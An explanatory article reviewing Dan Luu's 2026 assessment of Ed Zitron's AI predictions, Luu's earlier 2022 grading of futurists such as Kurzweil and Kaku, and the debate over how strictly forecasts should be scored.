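# Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron's predictions about AI

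## Dan Luu, Ed Zitron and the September 2026 essay

In his September 2026 essay *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the software engineer Dan Luu compared Zitron's predictions with what happened and judged roughly all of them wrong, along with the reasoning behind them. Zitron is a British newsletter writer and podcaster, and Luu describes him as the most widely cited AI skeptic he has come across. Since early 2024, Zitron has told a growing audience that AI models have stopped getting better, that they have little use, and that the companies selling them cannot make the business profitable.

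### Ed Zitron

Zitron began as a games journalist in Britain, writing for magazines and sites such as PC Zone and Eurogamer, then moved into public relations and founded his own agency, EZPR, in 2013. His newsletter's author page, *About Where's Your Ed At*, still lists him as chief executive of EZPR, which he describes as a media relations and primary research company. He may do little work there now. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) wrote in August that the newsletter started as a hobby alongside another job that he no longer really does, and that the newsletter's paid edition and his podcast are now his business. He did not name the other job, but it was most likely public relations.

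Zitron started his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, in 2020. It had about 49,250 subscribers around the end of 2024, according to his *Thank You*. Rose (2026) reported more than 80,000 in January in *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, a Guardian interview, and Zitron reported about 115,000 by August. Readers who pay $70 a year get an extra weekly issue, usually 10,000 to 18,000 words long. His podcast, Better Offline, grew out of the newsletter when the network Cool Zone Media recruited him. Penguin Random House plans to publish his book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, in mid-2027.

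In 2023 Zitron had a viral success with a post on what he calls the "rot economy", his theory that technology companies chase growth at the expense of their own products. He turned to AI later that year. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), he told Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that his interest began in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff's devotion to Altman struck Zitron as cultish. He looked for what the big companies earned from AI and found that none of them wanted to discuss it. In June 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year, and after that he dug into the losses.

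### What Zitron argues

Zitron claims that models have stopped improving, or improve too little to matter. He came close to saying this in March 2024, in *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, where he wrote that AI could do "not that much, and not much more in the future". By December 2024, in *Godot Isn't Making it*, he said flatly that the technology had peaked. He argued that developers, who had improved models by training them on more text with more computing power, were running out of good human-written text. He also holds that language models will always hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, because they produce answers by estimating what is likely to come next. He argued that this flaw makes them useless for a great many business tasks.

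He has repeated the claim every year since, though recently with concessions. In the November 2025 interview with Bateman, he said that today's models are "pretty much what they're always gonna be like". In IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, a mid-2026 interview, he said that models could do basically the same things as a year before, but allowed that they might be better at coding. In August 2026 he conceded that they can do more than they used to. Asked what they would be like in a year, he guessed they would do the same thing.

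Zitron supports his claim that AI has little use with business reports and his own experience. In the March 2024 post, he wrote that he had met only one person in the past year who used ChatGPT, a writer who wanted synonyms. He also cited Salesforce, a large business software company, whose finance chief expected no material contribution from its AI products that financial year. In December he added a report from The Information that between 0.1% and 1% of Microsoft's 440 million business customers were paying for Copilot, the company's AI assistant. ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users by then. Zitron mentioned that number, qualified it with "allegedly", and replied that OpenAI lost money on every prompt.

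Bateman told Zitron that, as a newlywed, he had used ChatGPT to work out whether to file taxes jointly or separately. Search engines could not answer the question with his figures, and it did not seem worth an accountant's fee. Zitron called this a better kind of search, said the idea of trusting ChatGPT with taxes terrified him, and rated such uses "pretty mediocre" compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars spent. By August 2026, Zitron was saying that he had pasted crash logs into a chatbot three or four times and got an answer, and had used one to install a Minecraft mod, which sort of worked. He grants that language models can speed up small pieces of work. The dispute is therefore over how much use would be enough, which makes this part of his case hard to judge right or wrong.

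Zitron wrote in December 2024 that OpenAI was on course to lose more than $5 billion that year, spending $2.35 for every dollar it took in, and that Anthropic was on course to lose more than $2.7 billion. A year later he told Bateman, citing internal figures from documents he had seen, that OpenAI had spent $12.4 billion on inference between the start of 2024 and the end of September 2025. Inference is the running of a trained model to answer users. He estimated OpenAI's revenue from the 20% share it pays to Microsoft, and concluded that inference alone was costing the company two or three times what it earned. He believed that no AI company made a profit even on inference, though he admitted that he could not speak for companies other than OpenAI.

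From this he infers how the crash will happen. AI companies sell access to their models below cost, other companies build products on those prices, and when the AI companies start charging the full cost, their customers cannot afford it. He calls this the "subprime AI crisis". He argued in an interview with IT Brew that something like it had begun. In the spring of 2026, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved business customers to billing by the token, the fragment of text in which the industry measures use. Bills had risen from a couple of hundred dollars a person to between $1,500 and $3,000, and customers were cutting back. By an AI bubble he means that investment in AI far exceeds what its revenue can repay, and that the boom will end in a crash. He was still making this argument on November 20, 2026, when he complained in *Bursting Bubbles* (Zitron, 2026) that people who call a bubble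 early are told that being early is the same as being wrong.

These claims are independent, since a company can lose money on a product that keeps improving or profit from one that has stalled. Bateman asked Zitron whether one must think the technology is bad to believe in the bubble. Zitron answered that one can dislike the technology without hating it, and that the finances override any hope. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, though, he had tied the two closely. He argued that the point of buying ever more chips was to get better models from more computing power, and that if this no longer worked, there was little reason to keep buying. If models did go on improving, he would lose this argument for a fall in spending and have to rest his case on costs and prices.

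Luu ranks the claims in the opposite order. He is interested in capability, meaning what a model can do, rather than what it earns or costs. He also scored financial predictions for completeness, but writes that if some AI company collapses, he will find it pretty uninteresting, because the models and their effects on society would remain.

### Dan Luu and the essay

Luu writes long posts on his website about software, hardware and the habits of technology companies. He worked at Google in 2013 and draws on that time when he discusses Zitron's account of the company. In 2022 Luu reviewed old predictions by well-known futurists and found them generally wrong. The essay on Zitron is a loose sequel to that review.

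Luu begins by disclosing his interests because, he says, AI skeptics often dismiss anyone who answers them as a self-interested liar. He does not work at an AI lab or at a company that supplies the labs. His only stakes in AI companies are through ordinary index funds and some early-stage investments, which have a smaller share in AI than is usual. Some years ago he interviewed at an AI lab and failed the phone screen, badly by his account. He later qualified the point about suppliers, adding that his employer may well have sold some data to AI labs, for perhaps as much as half a percent of its revenue over the years the labs have existed.

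Despite Luu's disclosure, a commenter on the discussion site Metafilter falsely claimed that he worked at Nvidia, whose chips AI companies buy to train and run their models. A few people made the same claim to him directly. If true, it would have undermined his disclosure. Luu replied in the essay that he does not work there and has only a few friends who do, and that anyone can easily check this from public information.

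Luu says he has never held a strong position for or against AI progress. His rule is that when something is already happening, the people who call it impossible are probably wrong. This description is fair but incomplete. He has criticized futurists for promising too much, and he thinks little of some of the best-known measurements of AI progress. But he has also written since 2015 that people underestimate how far AI can displace human workers, so he was not entirely neutral when he came to Zitron's work. The essay's tone isn't neutral either. Luu calls much of what Zitron says nonsense and is almost as harsh about the people who believe it. His leanings don't affect whether a prediction came true, but they could affect how he interprets a loosely worded one.

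Luu began the review after seeing a screenshot of a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's record of predictions. He had slept four hours and was too tired for real work. The post came from a forum for enthusiasts of fast AI progress, and Luu could not tell whether its author had picked the predictions fairly, so he checked for himself.

Luu found that Zitron had been wrong about both AI's capabilities and its finances, and that his arguments failed as well as his forecasts. Luu judges arguments and forecasts separately because a forecaster can reason well and be unlucky, or guess right for bad reasons. He adds that Zitron stated some of the failed predictions with about as much confidence as language can express. The record runs to November 2025. Most of the later predictions Luu saw were either unfalsifiable or had yet to resolve.

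Luu edited the essay after publishing it. A reader pointed out that a prediction Luu had taken to be about OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably about the earlier GPT-4.5. Luu reread Zitron's post, agreed, noted that the wording was unclear, and changed the entry. He also added his replies to people who had written to him, including the Nvidia denial. ChatGPT and Claude had checked the facts before publication and found minor mistakes, which he fixed. He still thinks several errors almost certainly remain, because checking a long stretch of bad reasoning makes a person sloppy.

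### Why people cite Zitron

Luu thinks Zitron's record is worth checking because, as he sees it, people cite Zitron as someone who has looked at the numbers, which lets them say that the numbers support them. Luu thinks Zitron's figures don't add up to an argument, but that this hardly matters to the people who cite him.

His description of arguments on internet forums also fits much of the press coverage. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap model shook the AI industry in January 2025, the radio program On the Media interviewed Zitron for *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*. That September the Financial Times ran a profile of him by Tabby Kinder, and Talking Biz News, in *The tech blogger who doesn't hold back*, highlighted its lines about his "sneering manifestos" and viral following. Carnegie promoted Bateman's interview by calling Zitron's work on AI finances essential reading even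 for his critics. In The Guardian, Rose called him "doggedly detail-oriented" and compared him with Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 financial crash, but added that the AI bubble would not necessarily burst. In 2026 Zitron also appeared on CNBC, MS NOW and the BBC.

In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, published on September 3, within days of Luu's essay, the blogger Nick Heer (2026) wrote that outlets were publishing soft interviews with Zitron when they should have been examining his record. Heer's example was Vanity Fair, whose interviewer asked a single question about Zitron's wrong predictions since 2024 and let him brush it off by saying he had learned a lot since. Heer does not object to skepticism about AI. Financial experts and more reputable journalists have raised plenty of concerns about the spending and the valuations, Heer wrote, and people who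 remember Zitron as just another of these critics forget how incendiary and conspiratorial his writing is. Because AI has so many boosters, Heer thinks the popular press should give the role of skeptic to someone better qualified and more accurate.

The complaint is fair to only some of the coverage. Bateman argued with Zitron at length over whether ChatGPT was useful, and IT Brew's reporter challenged him on what he counts as AI. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, also from 2026, called him the most prolific person making the case for a bubble and, after several hundred thousand words of his, expressed regret that nobody was making it better. Editors also have a reason to contact him apart from his forecasts, because he published figures on what OpenAI and Anthropic spend when the companies disclosed very little. Heer does not say who the better critics are. Luu suggests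 one, who writes as whitequark and has a much smaller audience than Zitron. Luu finds whitequark's reasoning sound but disagrees with the conclusions.

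## The 2022 review of futurists that the essay continues

Luu wrote the 2022 review because he had been reading forecasts of the problems humanity will face in 10 to 50 years and wondered how accurate they were. Almost nobody who makes such forecasts today has been doing it long enough to have a track record, so he reviewed earlier forecasters, whose predicted dates had passed, to see which methods had worked. He planned to judge current forecasters by their methods in a later post. The review is about 30,000 words long.

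### How Luu chose and graded the predictions

Luu took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones to avoid choosing them himself. He reviewed eight and left out six. He excluded the physicist Stephen Hawking because most of his forecasts were too far in the future to grade, and the musician Laurie Anderson because he found little from her except song lyrics that supposedly predicted the September 11, 2001 attacks.

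He then collected predictions, mainly from books. In the 2026 essay, Luu recalled reading several books whole and generally stopping only when an author became repetitive. He stopped fairly often, including somewhere in the middle of *Visions*, by the physicist Michio Kaku, and partway through Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*. He graded only the introduction and first main chapter of *Futurewise*, by the business writer Patrick Dixon, then skimmed the rest and found it no more accurate. He took the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions from a list on Wikipedia and the designer Buckminster Fuller's from a single interview. He started Kaku's and Dixon's books at the beginning, so he was not picking out their worst passages.

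Luu graded the predictions as written and counted near misses as wrong. He left out any statement that something "may" happen, because no outcome would make it wrong. One example was Kaku's statement that it may be possible by 2020 for anyone to keep their DNA code on a CD. He also left out most predictions that something already under way would continue. A prediction with several parts counted as correct only if every part came true. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only the book-sized computers came true, so Luu marked the prediction wrong.

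Luu generously marked Dixon correct for predicting that software would always have bugs. Dixon's reason was that new chips come out so fast that programmers never finish rewriting their code for the previous ones. Luu considers this explanation completely wrong, since very few bugs arise that way.

Luu did not always grade predictions by their literal wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would be able to give their computers spoken commands, and Luu marked this correct because it was technically possible, though he thought it failed in spirit. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 creative computers would be making their own art and music in all fields of the arts. Luu allowed that this might be technically true but marked it wrong because it was nowhere near true in spirit. He left three of Kurzweil's predictions ungraded, two on nanotechnology and one on flying vehicles, saying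 that the rest of the record was so poor that looking them up would not matter. With 59 graded predictions, changing one verdict moves the score by less than two percentage points.

### The scores

| Forecaster | What the score covers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 4 of 59 (7%) |
| Patrick Dixon | The opening of *Futurewise* (1998) | 8 of 79 (10%) |
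| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 4.5 of 9 (50%) |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Bets, by Caplan's own count | 23 of 23 (100%) |

Luu did not properly score the other five futurists. Toffler and John Naisbitt, the author of *Megatrends*, were too vague. Jacque Fresco and the physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote mostly about dates still to come, and Luu could find too few predictions by Fuller. He found no correct predictions among those he could check from Fresco, O'Neill or Fuller. Naisbitt's one concrete prediction, about the price of home computers, was also wrong, but Luu thought Naisbitt had a better general sense of where the world was going than most of the others. Naisbitt avoided a score near zero because he wrote vaguely, which would also have prevented a good score.

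Every futurist on Wikipedia's list had done badly, so Luu added some people he remembered as having been right, including Yegge and Caplan, for comparison. He says this could introduce a lot of bias. If enough people make predictions, a few will be right by luck, and those are the ones others remember. Luu doubts that Yegge was just lucky, because Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him.

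The comparison is uneven in other ways too. Yegge, who had worked at Amazon, was writing about his own industry and mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu replies that the futurists' short-range predictions were also far less than 50% accurate. Caplan bets against people who have said something rash, and usually takes the safe side. He still needed some luck to win his 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, because Britain left a month after that date. Luu points out that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is nearly certain, so a reader can learn very little about the future from Caplan's 100% record.

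### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

Kurzweil's score mattered most to Luu because people so often cite him as a forecaster with a proven record. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed all 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 correct and another 12 essentially correct, meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. He was still quoting that figure to Fortune (2017). The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated it in an article and called it stunning. Diamandis and Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University, which sold nine-day courses to executives for $15,000, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* observed that such ventures depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

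Diamandis's article linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as evidence for the 86% figure. Luu graded the list as it stood when the article appeared and found 4 of the 59 predictions correct. Counting three borderline cases he had left out as correct would make it 7 out of 62, or 11%.

In 2026 Luu mistakenly described the 7% as Kurzweil's accuracy on the exact predictions that he had supposedly got 86% right. Kurzweil's 147 predictions were all for 2009, whereas the Wikipedia list has about 40 predictions for 2019 and only about 15 for 2009. Luu had fairly tested the evidence that Diamandis offered, but he had not regraded Kurzweil's own count.

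The researcher Stuart Armstrong came closer to doing that in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. They graded 42% "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim to be right more than half the time and was very bad at assessing himself, but was still an acceptable forecaster. Luu objects that too few people graded too few of the statements for the averages to mean much. That is a reason not to rely on the 42%, but none of these graders came near 86%.

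Luu also looked at how Kurzweil had gone wrong, and found a habit he calls "rounding up". Luu's best example is a 2001 forecast about life expectancy. Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, that this gain was growing, and that it would exceed a year per year within ten years. From then on, a person's remaining years would increase faster than they ran out, so life expectancy would have no limit.

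The starting figure was wrong. Life expectancy in the United States, where Kurzweil seems to have been looking, was rising by about 0.2 years per year, and by only 0.1 among the groups that already lived longest. The worldwide figure was 0.3, but most of that came from poorer countries catching up as fewer people there died early, which is weak evidence of how long the longest-lived people can live. The forecast needs the yearly gain to reach one year, which means doubling from 0.5, but growing fivefold from 0.2 or tenfold from 0.1.

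Kurzweil also did not plot life expectancy, although he recommends plotting curves for other forecasts. Since 1950 it had followed a roughly straight line that was starting to flatten, so a plot would have led him to forecast slowing gains. By 2016 he had moved the date for unlimited life expectancy to 2029, 18 years later than the date he had given 15 years earlier.

### What Luu thinks separates good predictors from bad

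Luu's main finding is that the futurists applied one or two big ideas to every subject and knew the subjects only well enough to chat about them at a party. Kurzweil's idea was that progress keeps accelerating, and Kaku's was quantum mechanics. Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020 because it was not a quantum device, and fiber optics to survive because they were. Luu says that a brief talk with a chip engineer around 2000, or even with an undergraduate in the field, would have been enough to learn that the fast gains in computer speed were at risk of ending.

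Getting a trend right was also not enough to make an accurate prediction. Dixon predicted, roughly correctly, that phone lines would keep getting cheaper. He concluded that households would have a great many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to replace landlines for most uses.

The people who did well knew their fields in detail. Besides Yegge and Caplan, Luu looked at memos that Microsoft's leaders wrote in the 1990s, which became public through the antitrust case against the company. The leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system, and they described how Microsoft could lose control of it, as it later did. Their predictions have no dates, so Luu could not score them, but he considers their general picture of the future about as good as Yegge's. Detailed knowledge did not guarantee accurate predictions, since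 Steve Ballmer, a later Microsoft chief executive, had information just as good when he said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

Good predictors also went back over their mistakes. When Luu first reviewed Yegge's predictions, Yegge responded that people had scored him a little too generously. The futurists mostly advertised their successes. Luu points out that someone who gets 4% of 500 predictions right still has 20 successes to list on a book jacket.

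Luu had written nearly all of the review before he read the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, and was pleased to find that it mostly agreed with him. Both found that people who explain everything with one big idea predict badly. But Tetlock's best forecasters were mostly working outside their own fields and made up for it by studying the data, while Luu's had worked in their industries for years. Tetlock also found that the accuracy of expert forecasts approached chance about five years out, and some of Luu's predictors did better than that. Luu suggests this is because they were predicting whether a trend would continue, which is easier than predicting when a revolution will break out.

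Luu's conclusion about the futurists is well supported, because he did not choose them and can quote their bad reasoning. His conclusion about expertise is weaker, because it depends on a few people he remembered because they had been right. One of them, Caplan, does not fit the conclusion, since Luu never examined his reasoning.

### The dispute over strict grading

A few months before Luu's review, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the large grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, had judged futurists much more favorably. He was arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and people kept telling him that long-range predictions never work. So for *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022), he asked the research group Arb to grade predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.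 He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. Most of the predictions were about events at least 30 years ahead.

Arb judged 23 of Asimov's predictions correct, 29 incorrect and 14 ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky left out the last group and got 44%. By the same method Clarke scored 47% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad, and concluded that the three together had done about as well as a thoughtful person might at something they tried casually. He acknowledged that there was no standard for what counts as a good score, and that others might read the results differently.

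Luu thinks that Karnofsky was rounding up too, since a near miss is still a miss. If all ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Luu would exclude the truly ambiguous cases, so his own figures would be somewhere in between. He also found that Arb's correct predictions included statements he would not call predictions, such as a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sports. He accepts that the three novelists would still score well above the futurists he reviewed after such changes.

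Arb was willing to be corrected and offered to pay for reports of errors. It had graded as correct Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft. A reader objected to this grade in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. The Arb member who had collected the data agreed and changed the grade to ambiguous, but the reader replied that the prediction was simply wrong.

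Kurzweil was the only forecaster whom both Luu and Karnofsky judged. Karnofsky rated him between mediocre and fine, relying on Armstrong's 2013 results and a 2020 follow-up. In the follow-up, 34 volunteers graded 105 predictions about 2019, and 12% of the grades were "true". Luu objected that this is not the share of predictions that came true, because it counts individual grades and graders had skipped predictions as they liked. He averaged the grades for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true".

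A user of LessWrong, the forum where Armstrong had published, replied to Luu with his own count. Removing the nine graders who had skipped the most predictions didn't change the totals he checked, but the choice of average did. Three predictions had a mean grade that rounded to "true", six had a median of "true", and 14 had "true" as their most common grade, so Kurzweil was 3%, 6% or 13% accurate depending on the average used. The user thought Luu's method gave too much weight to a few graders who had misread a prediction or got their facts wrong. He judged the 14 himself and considered eight of them true, and five or six of those not obvious in 1999. But he agreed with Luu that nobody should simply trust the averages.

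Kurzweil's score depends partly on how a grader divides the text into predictions, as one example about privacy shows. In the Wikipedia list's version, by 2019 public places and workplaces will be monitored everywhere, with all actions recorded permanently, privacy will be a major political issue, and some people will protect themselves with unbreakable codes. Luu marked this wrong because the monitoring was true only of some public spaces in some countries. Armstrong's volunteers graded a similar passage from the book, in which practically every move would be stored in a database somewhere, but which didn't mention the monitoring of public places. They rated it the second most accurate of the 105. If Luu had split his version into three predictions and accepted the two about privacy and codes, Kurzweil's score would have risen from 4 of 59 to 6 of 61, or from 7% to 10%. Splitting predictions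 this way throughout the list could change the score much more. Giving credit for being right in general direction also makes a difference, raising Yegge's score from 50% to between 78% and 89% in Luu's grading.

Luu has a good answer to the argument that bold forecasters deserve leniency. Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as the absence of a global economic collapse and the wide use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading steadily when he wrote. A forecaster who is right only about safe things should not get extra credit for wild predictions. The best evidence for leniency is the five or six less obvious successes that the LessWrong user found, but these are few among 105 predictions.

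Karnofsky used the futurists' record in his argument about AI. He thought that if novelists guessing off the cuff had done tolerably well, AI forecasters who spend thousands of hours on their reports and state probabilities should do better. Luu was not persuaded. He took as his example a report Karnofsky relied on, which gave about an 80% chance that AI would transform the world by 2100. Luu wrote that the answer depended heavily on how cheap computing would become, and that the people guessing at this were not specialists in chips. He argued that stating a probability does not make such a guess any better. A reader pointed out that Luu had misdescribed how the report's model worked. Luu corrected the error and called it fairly major, but did not think it changed his conclusion.

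## Which statements to score and which to leave out

Luu built his 2026 list by asking ChatGPT for Zitron's predictions, without telling it to favor right or wrong ones. He then read or skimmed the posts it linked to and removed the entries where it had misread them. Most of these were failed predictions that Luu, going by the text, did not think Zitron had made. Luu also removed statements that no outcome by any date could prove wrong, and statements so certain to come true that they were uninformative.

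Luu could not reuse his 2022 method of reading until a predictor started to repeat himself, because Zitron repeats himself constantly and Luu would have stopped after grading a few predictions. That method suits a book whose author takes up a new subject in each chapter, but not a newsletter that returns to the same few companies every week, where a claim about one product that specifies a date may appear in the middle of a familiar argument.

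The statements kept for scoring make claims that an outsider can check. Tsai (2026) quoted two of them in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*. Zitron said that Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, would sell at a fire-sale price and could not plausibly fetch $10 billion. He also said that the AI bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026".

Luu also checked the Reddit post that had prompted his review. Its author had picked high-profile failures, some of which sounded absurd, but Luu did not think this was unfair, because the less dramatic predictions he looked into were just as wrong. He did find one error. The post listed as refuted a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it had raised a lot more money. Luu could not tell whether the Reddit author was biased or had made an honest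 mistake.

### Collapse, or raise a lot more money

Luu didn't count the statement that OpenAI would either raise more money or collapse as a miss, since one of the two outcomes had happened. He didn't count it as a hit either, because he considers it nearly tautological. OpenAI's own projections had its costs exceeding its revenue, and a company in that position has to find money or close, unless someone buys it. If there was a 99.9% chance that OpenAI would run short, there was about a 99.9% chance that it would either raise more or collapse. A forecaster can make any number of such statements, and enough of them would improve his Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, without making his bolder forecasts any more believable.

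The statement is slightly more informative than that, because a company with enough cash can lose money for two years without raising more. But OpenAI did not have enough cash to do so. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and was losing about $5 billion a year.

Two of Zitron's posts from 2024 make the argument at length and in more specific terms than Luu's summary. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, published in July, Zitron wrote that he was not saying OpenAI would "for sure collapse", but that it would have to do five things to last more than two years. It would have to manage its awkward dependence on Microsoft, raise more money than any startup in history and keep doing so, cut the cost of its models enormously, and find uses for them that no researcher had thought of. Fifth, those uses would have to create new jobs and automate existing ones on a scale that justified the spending. Raising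 money would therefore not be enough by itself. He expected OpenAI to raise one more huge round, but called raising several "possible, but very, very unlikely".

This gives the Reddit author some support, because someone who says that a company must do one of two things, and then calls one of them very unlikely, is in effect predicting the other. At least one reader took it that way at the time. *It's only making a few people money, and they're mostly bad* (October 2024), a Metafilter post, summarized Zitron as saying that OpenAI had basically no way to survive more than another couple of years.

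The July post was wrong about repeated funding, which it had treated as unlikely. After the $6.6 billion, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025 and, a year later, the $122 billion that The Argument mentions. That is about $169 billion in all, while Zitron had guessed that OpenAI needed $20 billion over two years to survive. His defenders could reply that OpenAI also met his other conditions, for example by finding new uses for its models in programming. That would save the forecast, but they would have to give up his claim that the models had stopped improving.

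In October 2024, Zitron wrote in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business* that he could not see how the company would last another two years unless something significantly changed, such as a breakthrough in energy or computing efficiency. OpenAI was still in business when the two years ran out in October 2026. The prediction is still hard to mark wrong, because he did not say how big a change would count, and computing gets more efficient all the time.

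Zitron may also deserve more credit for his fundraising forecasts. In July 2024 he wrote that OpenAI would have to raise at least $3 billion, and more likely $10 billion, probably within six months. It raised $6.6 billion in October. He then wrote that it would need at least as much again by July 2025, at a valuation of at least $175 billion. The March 2025 round valued it at $300 billion. The sizes and dates of these rounds weren't certain in advance. The second forecast was easier to make because the New York Times had reported that OpenAI's own fundraising documents pointed to more fundraising within the year. He was also writing about what OpenAI would need, which isn't quite a forecast that investors would provide the money.

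Luu was right to leave out the combined statement, but its parts should be scored separately. Zitron gets two modest hits for twice predicting that OpenAI would raise its next round, and a miss for doubting that it could keep raising money. The miss matters more because his case for a collapse depended on that doubt.

Other people's forecasts of OpenAI's failure have the same problem. Tangermann, in *Financial Expert Says OpenAI Is on the Verge of Running Out*, reported Sebastian Mallaby's prediction that OpenAI could run out of money "over the next 18 months". The prediction has a date and no alternative outcome, but because of the word "could", Mallaby wouldn't be proved wrong if OpenAI survived the 18 months. Tangermann also wrote that Mallaby expects OpenAI to go bust, which leaves out the hedge, much as the Reddit author left out half of Zitron's sentence.

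### Claims about the present and claims without dates

Luu did not score false statements about the present. In December 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year before, and he later told IT Brew much the same. Luu points out that these statements together imply almost no progress between December 2023 and August 2026. He considers the defense that Zitron was speaking loosely and may have meant that things changed by 1% in a year, which would add up over a century. Luu replies that this would still amount to very little over three years.

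Leaving out these statements about the past and present reduced the number of errors counted against Zitron, but it also excluded some of his most useful work. For example, his figures for what OpenAI spends on running its models don't count in his favor in a review of predictions, however accurate they are.

Luu also left out open-ended predictions. Zitron wrote that progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, would never happen. Luu calls this fuzzy and hard to judge. Scoring it could only have hurt Zitron, because no amount of waiting can prove that something will never happen. In another post, Zitron wrote that a company would have to add subscriptions, and implied this would happen soon. Luu thinks this was arguably wrong, but scoring it could only have helped Zitron, since he could always say that the subscriptions were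 still to come.

Luu finds that Zitron made open-ended claims more often after writing that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Zitron said he stood by his prediction, but proposed to set out the conditions under which the bubble would pop, rather than a date. Luu wonders whether this was a reaction to having been wrong so often. Zitron had also made undated claims from early on. In September 2024, he wrote in *The Subprime AI Crisis* that the boom "will ultimately collapse".

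Zitron (2025), in *AI Bubble 2027*, listed such terms. He hesitated to offer a timeline, so he described what would have to happen first. The chipmaker Nvidia's growth would slow, venture capital would start to run out, and OpenAI or Anthropic would fail. At least one of the big technology companies would rein in its spending on AI. CoreWeave, which builds data centers and rents out their computing power, would also fail.

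Most of these statements are hard to score. Nvidia's growth has to slow at some point, as every company's does. A list of things that must happen before a bubble bursts can only turn out wrong if the bubble bursts without one of them. Zitron also claimed that many of his earlier warning signs had come true, including "big, stupid magic tricks" by OpenAI, and gave the launch of GPT-5 as the main example. He had already applied the same sign in September 2024 to the launch of o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, so it seems to fit any launch he dislikes.

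Zitron still gave some dates. The post is about what could happen in the next 18 months, and it cites a venture capitalist's estimate that funding would run out in six quarters, which Zitron put at around February 2027. That date has not arrived. In the same post he criticized *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, for using made-up company names, and called its writers cowards who "can't even commit to a prediction". *AI 2027* did put dates on its events. By July 2026 Zitron had stopped giving dates for his predictions about OpenAI, at least in the newsletter that Quartz (2026) quoted, where he wrote about what would follow "once OpenAI collapses".

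Leaving dates out is reasonable, because nobody can reliably say when a bubble will burst, and a critic can be right about what an asset is worth but wrong by years about the timing. But Econlib's *99 lead balloons* argues that calling an asset a bubble still implies that it is overpriced and a bad long-term investment, even if its price rises for a while first. It cites a blogger who had called Bitcoin a bubble ten years earlier, at $30. Anyone who bought at that price and held on would have made a fortune. A grader could test Zitron in the same way, by comparing investors' returns from AI companies with what they would have earned elsewhere, but would have to choose the holding period for him.

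### Whether criticism is forecasting at all

In *The Reverent in the Right*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) defends criticism more generally, without mentioning Luu or Zitron. He argues that critics offer diagnoses instead of forecasts. They describe what is wrong with an arrangement of power, and when people ignore them, the trouble runs its course. Recht thinks it unfair that people credit a successful forecaster with secret powers but use the word "hater" for a critic who foresaw the same thing.

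Recht's evidence is a reading list on AI that he put together in 2019. It includes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who treats the idea of a godlike AI as a way for engineers to avoid their unease about capitalism's drive for growth, and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who criticizes people who worry about superintelligence. Recht thinks these essays hold up well, though he grants that none of the writers would have expected AI to work so well for programming.

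The distinction fits Chiang, whose claim is about engineers' motives and doesn't depend on what the models could do in 2026. It also fits parts of Zitron's work, such as his theory of the "rot economy". When a user called simianwords posted a list of failed predictions on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, another reader defended Zitron in much the same way, writing that his predictions "aren't relevant" while his analysis and data are.

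But Zitron also made forecasts, including a maximum price for Cursor and a date for the end of the bubble. Recht himself grades other people's forecasts. He calls the concrete predictions in *AI 2027* a mixed bag and notes that the stock market has not risen by the 30% that the scenario predicted for this year. A diagnosis without a date can also lose credibility. If Zitron's diagnosis is that OpenAI cannot sustain itself, each year the company survives and grows is some evidence against that diagnosis.

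### Weak points in the list

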